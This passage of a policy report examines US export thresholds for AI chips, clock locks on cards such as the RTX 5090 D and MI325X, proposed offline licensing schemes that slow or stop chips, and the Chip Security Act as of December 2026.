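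The 5090 D's core clock remains adjustable. An overclocker ran one at 3.4 GHz, using liquid nitrogen and a modified board, with a power draw of about 1,000 W. The effect on AI speed depends on how the restriction works. If it cuts AI operations per cycle by a fixed share, raising the clock from the advertised 2.407 GHz to 3.4 GHz would raise the TPP from 4,750 to about 6,710, almost the same as the ordinary card's. If it caps operations per second, a faster clock wouldn't raise the TPP. A data centre couldn't run thousands of cards on liquid nitrogen, but it would need to raise the TPP by only about 1% to pass the 4,800 threshold.

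### The thresholds of January 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set much higher thresholds for some data-centre chips bound for China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still need a licence for these chips, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, where it previously presumed it would refuse them. The change covers exports from the United States, not shipments from third countries.

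The rule names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Both qualify without a clock lock, but by very different margins. The H200 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion at its top clock of 2,100 MHz and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | Advertised clock | TPP | Threshold | Clock at the threshold | Clock headroom |
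|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 2,520 MHz | 5,285 | 4,800 | 2,289 MHz | None (10% over the limit) |
| RTX 4090 D | 2,520 MHz | 4,707 | 4,800 | 2,570 MHz | 2.0% |
| RTX 5090 D, if its limit works per cycle | 2,407 MHz | 4,750 | 4,800 | 2,432 MHz | 1.1% |
| H200 | 1,830 MHz | 15,830 | 21,000 | 2,427 MHz | 33% |
| MI325X | 2,100 MHz | 20,919 | 21,000 | 2,108 MHz | 0.4% |

The H200 stays far below the limit even at its highest setting of 1,980 MHz, but the MI325X has only 8 MHz to spare. If a controller adjusted the MI325X's clock in steps of 10 MHz, one step up would put it over the threshold. A firmware ceiling at 2,100 MHz could therefore be a useful safeguard for the MI325X if BIS ever decided that the highest reachable clock counts.

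The memory limit also restricts token production, which a core-clock lock barely slows.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory has to certify that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are at or below the values in the application. The laboratory can test a representative sample of its own choosing. The applicant also has to declare the chip's peak power draw at its maximum TPP, but the rule doesn't require the laboratory to confirm that figure.

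A timed test can't measure TPP directly, because TPP is a theoretical maximum, and the test can't show how fast a chip would run without its lock. The rule doesn't require the laboratory to try to exceed the declared clock, but a laboratory assessing a locked chip should try anyway. It should also check how many processor blocks are enabled and where the clock ceiling is stored.

The rule leaves little room for new, slowed-down versions of faster chips. NVIDIA's B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second. A maker could get it below both thresholds by locking its core clock at just under 58% of normal and its memory clock at just under 81%. But the rule covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. It also caps the total TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau at half the total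 TPP of that product the maker has shipped to American customers. A version sold only in China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero.

A maker might argue that a locked B200 is the same product as an ordinary one. The applicant would then have to explain why the specifications had changed since launch, and BIS would have to decide whether the lock was good enough. If BIS accepted both points, counting TPP instead of chips would let the maker export more locked chips than unlocked ones. A maker that had sold 100,000 chips in the United States could send China 50,000 unlocked chips, or 100,000 locked at half their TPP. The owner could then double the total TPP of the locked chips by breaking the locks.

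### Compliant products and moving thresholds

Chipmakers have a reasonable argument for building products to fit a threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes thresholds so that companies know what they may sell, and it intends chips below them to be legal. In comments that BIS summarised in 2023, companies and trade groups said that revenue from China pays for research in the United States, and that Chinese suppliers would replace American ones where the rules were too broad. BIS agreed that trade with China matters and said it wanted focused controls.

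Regulators object that a chip can stay under an export threshold and still defeat the threshold's purpose. After the 2022 rule, BIS learned that some chips the rule didn't restrict offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did, so it replaced the test a year later. The A800, which had kept the A100's full TPP of 4,992, was over the new limit. DeepSeek's use of the H800 to train V3 suggests that BIS had reason to worry.

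In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off and it still enabled AI work, she would "control it the very next day". NVIDIA launched the RTX 4090 D later that month. The company had also designed the H20, a data-centre chip with a TPP of about 2,370, to fit below the 2,400 threshold. Its fast memory made it good at producing tokens. In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA it would need a licence to export the chip.

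A clock lock is especially vulnerable to this objection because a locked chip can have exactly the same hardware as the restricted product, whereas the A800 had slower links. A regulator who doubts the lock would have to treat the chip as the restricted product. The maker could best respond by providing evidence about the lock, such as the results of independent attempts to break it, and by backing up the firmware ceiling with a limit set in fuses.

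The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also become more sceptical of performance claims. In January 2025 it noted that chip designers might misstate what their products can do, and that foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, couldn't easily check. BIS therefore turned to features that manufacturers can verify, such as the production process and the number of transistors. A foundry or packaging company now has to presume that an advanced chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. It can rebut this presumption with performance figures from an approved or authorised designer. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company has to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit is somewhat higher in later years.

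A clock lock doesn't remove transistors, so it can't help a chip pass that test. An established designer such as NVIDIA can still rely on its datasheet. For an unknown designer offering a large chip with a low locked clock, the lock wouldn't help at this stage, however secure it was.

Thresholds can also rise, as they did in January 2026. A maker with unsold stock would then be better off with a ceiling in signed firmware, which it can raise, than with one in fuses.

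An exporter should confirm both the 3A090 entry and the licence policy in the current regulations before fixing a clock ceiling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated the whole entry in a February 2025 correction, including a worldwide licence requirement for part a. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the broader rule on the spread of AI from which that requirement came. The correction and the January 2026 rule don't by themselves establish which thresholds were in force in December 2026. Checking is particularly important for a chip like the MI325X, which would be over the limit if the threshold fell by 0.4%.

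## Tying a chip's speed to a renewable licence

A permanent clock ceiling slows legally bought and smuggled chips equally, whereas a renewable licence lets an authority slow some owners' chips and not others. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. If those chips had needed a new licence every month to keep running at full speed, the US government could have stopped issuing licences when it learned of the diversion, without having to find the chips first.

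Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip doesn't need a permanent network connection. The owner only has to deliver a new licence from time to time, over the internet or on a storage device. If no new licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops by default. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* justifies this default by noting that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

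### How a chip gets its licence

The exchange has five steps:

1. The chip generates a nonce, and the owner sends it to the authority along with the chip's identifier.
2. The authority decides whether to approve the chip. If it does, it uses its private key to sign a licence that contains the nonce and an amount of use.
3. The owner loads the licence into the chip. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, and checks that the nonce is the one it has just issued.
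4. The chip adds the licensed amount to a stored allowance, then subtracts from the allowance as it works.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice or copying it to another chip. This works only if nonces never repeat. If they are 128-bit random numbers, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences.

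### One licence period in numbers

The imaginary chip in the sample specification can perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 2,000 MHz. Suppose it runs at that speed while licensed, and each licence allows 10²¹ operations. At 40% utilisation, the licence lasts:

10²¹ / (0.4 × 1,000 trillion per second) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

At 60% utilisation, it lasts 19 days. If the chip does no work, the licence doesn't run out at all.

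An owner of 10,000 of these chips needs 10,000 licences to run them all for one period. Together, those licences allow 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The authority can therefore cap the fleet's total compute by limiting how many licences it signs, which a clock ceiling can't do.

Counting clock cycles would be simpler than counting operations, since the sample chip already has a circuit for it. A 29-day licence at 2,000 MHz would allow 5 quadrillion cycles. But an owner could then get twice as many operations from each licence by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

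A careful owner requests the next licence before the current one runs out. If the chip has five days' allowance left when the authority refuses, it runs at full speed for five more days. In the worst case, the authority signs a licence the day before it discovers that someone has smuggled the chip, and the smuggler gets four more weeks of use. Shorter licences reduce that time but give an honest owner less time to cope if the authority's computers fail. The chip should also limit how much allowance it can store, or an owner could load a year's licences in advance and a refusal would have no effect until they ran out.

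The exchange confirms that a licence is new but not where the chip is. In the Malaysian case, the shell company could have forwarded nonces from China and sent back the licences. The authority would have kept signing until an inspection or a location check revealed that the chips had moved. A licensing scheme therefore also needs inspections or location checks.

### Three designs

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, published in 2024 by the US research institute RAND, examines two mechanisms that could restrict the use of US-designed chips. Ansari describes one idea from the paper, which would add logic to the H100 to compare counts from its existing performance counters with a maximum set in the licence. This approach is cheap because it builds on existing circuits, but firmware can access those counters.

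Petrie's 2024 design puts the licence check in signed firmware, so it could work on chips that owners already have. Like any firmware limit, it depends on rollback protection. An attacker with suitable equipment could still bypass it physically, though Petrie expected this to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie moves the check into thousands of security blocks in the chip's circuits. Each block generates its own nonces, verifies its own licences and keeps its own allowance. It also does a small job that the chip can't do without, such as sending data left or right depending on its address. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing that job. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

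A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The authority's public key is wired into each block, so the block contains no secret worth extracting. Petrie also suggests mixing several types of block so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all. Some could replace random nonces with a counter stored in one-time fuses, which would need about 2,000 fuse bits for five years of daily licences. Others could use a long shared secret instead of cryptography.

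The design is meant to stop a secret, billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, but Ansari doubts that circuits this small can resist well-equipped attackers.

If the authority issued licences twice a day for a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, it would have to produce about 230,000 signatures per second. That rate would be hard to achieve under the sample specification's rule that keys stay offline and two people authorise each use. Monthly licences would reduce the rate to about 3,900 per second, but signing would still have to be automatic. The authority would therefore need a separate key for licences and would have to protect it on a live system.

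| Design | Where the chip checks and counts | Can it work on existing chips? | What happens at the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Existing counters, with added logic | The counters exist, but the licence logic doesn't | The licence sets the maximum count | Firmware can access the counters |
| Petrie, 2024 | Signed firmware | Yes, if they have the required security features | The chip stops working | A single check that a physical attack could bypass |
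| *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, 2025 | Thousands of circuits across the chip | No | Each block stops an essential job | Requires new chips and many signatures |

None of these designs is ready for use against a determined owner. Ansari rates hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". On-chip metering, which includes RAND's counters and Petrie's security blocks, gets the third rating, "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari also places enforcement built into hardware, which includes off-switches and licence-controlled slowdowns, among the least mature mechanisms.

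Petrie's estimate that a firmware version could be in use within a year is more optimistic. A crude version that counted clock cycles might be possible that soon if the chips' owners cooperated. For rented chips, a government already has a simpler option, because cloud companies can check customers' identities and refuse service. Ansari rates those identity checks "near-term", the second-highest rating.

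### Slowing a chip or stopping it

Under CNAS's definition of offline licensing, a chip "throttles or turns off" when its licence runs out. Suppose an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its full speed. A fleet of 10,000 would then do as much work as 100 licensed chips. At 40% utilisation, the fleet would need about eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations, compared with 29 days at full speed. For training a large model, throttling this severe would be almost as restrictive as turning the chips off.

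Lowering the core clock can't by itself slow a chip to 1% of full speed. The H200's slowest clock is 345 MHz, about 17% of its highest setting. At 17% of full speed, the fleet would reach 10²⁵ operations in less than six months, and it might produce tokens at well over 17% of the normal rate. To reach 1%, the maker would have to block most of the clock's pulses, disable many processor blocks, or combine a lower clock with cache limits like those in the Princeton study.

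Slowing a chip when its licence expires has practical advantages over shutting it down. The owner can still save unfinished work, move it to other machines and install any update that a new licence may require. A clerical mistake by the authority only delays work, and an attacker who interrupts the supply of licences does less damage. The authority may also be more willing to refuse a licence when the consequences are milder, which would make its threat to do so more credible.

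The size of this benefit depends on the reduced speed. A company that serves customers may find chips running at 1% of full speed as useless as chips that are switched off, but at 50% it could keep its most important services running. The authority could use a mild slowdown for late paperwork and a severe one for proven smuggling. The owner would also have to renew licences carefully, because one chip with an expired licence can slow all the others in a synchronised training job.

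Petrie's security blocks are simpler to build for stopping a chip than for slowing it, because each block only has to stop letting operations through. To slow the chip, the blocks would have to let through a fixed fraction of operations, in step with one another so that the results stayed correct.

### Chips that already check for permission

Companies already sell hardware whose functions depend on a licence. According to CNAS, some chipmakers offer "operating licenses" that let them remotely deactivate certain features. Intel On Demand let owners of some Xeon server processors pay after purchase to switch on accelerators already in the chips. Apple's iPhones run only approved firmware and operating systems, which helps deter theft.

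These products show that a chip can check permissions reliably in ordinary commercial use, but they are weaker evidence that a licence could limit a hostile owner. An Intel customer who didn't pay for the extra features still had a working processor, and had little reason to spend millions attacking it. CNAS warns that such commercial mechanisms don't usually protect against a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

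### Lost keys, stolen keys and outages

The most obvious danger of licensing is that one failure could halt very many chips. If someone destroyed every copy of the authority's private key, no chip could get a new licence, and all of them would stop or slow down permanently once their allowances ran out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends storing the keys in specialised hardware and keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions.

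A thief who steals the authority's signing key can sign unlimited licences and free the chips from control. The authority couldn't replace the stolen key on existing chips if the matching public key was wired into their circuits. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects only one batch. A version of the scheme built in firmware could accept a new public key, but only where the owner installed the update.

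An outage at the authority or a broken network connection would also prevent renewals. Licences that last several days would give operators time to restore service. In an emergency, operators could send nonces and licences by satellite or carry them on storage devices.

Longer licences don't help after a power cut, because each block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A site with 10,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip would need 100 million new licences before it could resume work. A site that lost both power and communications in a storm would stay idle even if it had renewed its licences the day before. A design could instead keep the allowance in secure non-volatile memory, which Petrie's firmware version already requires.

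### Who controls the licence

A buyer who fully trusts the cryptography may still object to whoever holds the key. In 2025, after Chinese authorities asked about the security of its chips, NVIDIA denied that they contained kill switches or backdoors and argued that both were bad ideas for GPUs. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that location checks require neither. Offline licensing can't be defended in the same way, because an authority that can stop a chip by withholding a licence has a kill switch, even if it never sends an "off" signal.

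Supporters can reasonably distinguish a kill switch from surveillance. CNAS contrasts good designs with the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read private data. A licence check needs no such access, because the authority receives a nonce and an identifier and sends back a signed allowance. Petrie also aims for security blocks that can't leak data, alter calculations or stop legitimate use. To check for hidden changes, auditors would examine the final design, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips.

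These safeguards protect buyers from secret abuse, but a government could still openly refuse licences during a trade dispute. A contract might list the permitted reasons for refusal, though a foreign company would struggle to enforce it against the US government. Buyers therefore have reason to worry even if the chip works as advertised.

That fear could cost American companies sales. Transformer reports that two industry groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, called even location tracking "burdensome" in a July 2025 letter to Congress. Tracking requirements might also push foreign buyers towards Huawei, although its chips were well behind NVIDIA's. Licences that can slow or stop a chip would give those buyers a stronger reason to switch.

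A voluntary scheme would reduce this objection. Buyers could accept the licence in exchange for products that export rules would otherwise deny them. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that it might exempt such hardware from some controls. CNAS later recommended that the Commerce Department specify which security features would earn better treatment. Buyers who can get unrestricted chips elsewhere would probably refuse the offer.

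Several states could also share the power to sign licences, much as Petrie would divide it among several bodies. If five states each hold a key and any three can sign a licence, a thief needs three keys, and the chips keep working if two states lose their keys or refuse to sign. Any three states could still halt everyone's chips by jointly refusing to sign.

Two rival states can't strike this balance on their own. If either can sign licences alone, it can license its own chips without limit, and if both must sign, each can halt the other's chips. They would need to give some of the signing keys to other parties that both trust. The FlexHEG proposal has a similar arrangement for approving new rules. However, sharing keys among states does little to reassure a country that holds none.

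### Owners who refuse updates

Owners of existing chips can avoid a firmware licence, like a firmware ceiling, by never installing it. The incentives to update don't apply to smugglers.

Once a chip needs licences, its owner can no longer ignore firmware updates, because the authority can require current firmware before it signs a renewal. CNAS counts this as an advantage, since chips then receive security fixes that their owners might otherwise avoid. With monthly licences, nearly every active chip could have a fix within about a month.

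The same leverage worries buyers, since an update might add restrictions they never agreed to. A buyer could ask for the right to inspect each release and for a guarantee that security updates won't reduce the licensed speed. If the regulator and the maker both have to sign new firmware, as in the sample specification, neither can change the terms alone, but the buyer would still have to accept any change they both wanted.

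### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, US law didn't require AI chips to have a licence to operate. Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which deals with the location of chips but not their speed.

The *Chip Security Act*, as introduced by Huizenga (2025), could have led towards speed restrictions. It would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have included ways to slow or disable them. A committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

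The version in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dropped that item from the study. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require exporters to use a mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be:

- periodic inspections of the buyer's site;
- statements from a reliable company that it can account for all the chips;
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted server; or
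- another method that shows with significant confidence where the chip hasn't gone.

An exporter might therefore comply without changing the chip. Timed signals would require a firmware update and a network of servers. Transformer cites estimates of less than $1 million for the update and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the network, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year.

The June 2026 text also says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). Slowing a chip when its licence expires would hinder its capability, so the Act doesn't order the department to introduce such licences. It also doesn't forbid them under other laws, because it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

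The department could later require "enhanced" mechanisms, or decide not to require any. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculated from the committee's version that they might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passed. The June text keeps the same deadlines.

Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, after House and Senate leaders had agreed. People familiar with the negotiations said the bill had changed little. The final text wasn't yet public and Congress still had to vote, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The package would also limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nothing in Eastland's account suggests that it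 would introduce licences to operate a chip.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring licences to operate advanced chips, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Infobae doesn't report whether a chip without a licence would stop or only slow down, or who would sign the licences.

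Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the current Act's requirements. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), he recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but says they never put it in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The assurance Foster describes was about chip tracking, so it doesn't show that NVIDIA could build a secure operating licence or would agree to build one.

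NVIDIA has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. It announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement, and The Standard reported that it had signalled it was open to supporting government limits on exports to US adversaries. Neither step involves disabling chips after sale.

The Democrats, Foster's party, will have more power when the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts their majorities at no fewer than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those margins are short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a licensing bill would need either President Trump's consent or substantial Republican support. The Chip Security Act had substantial Republican support in committee, but that version covered only chip tracking.
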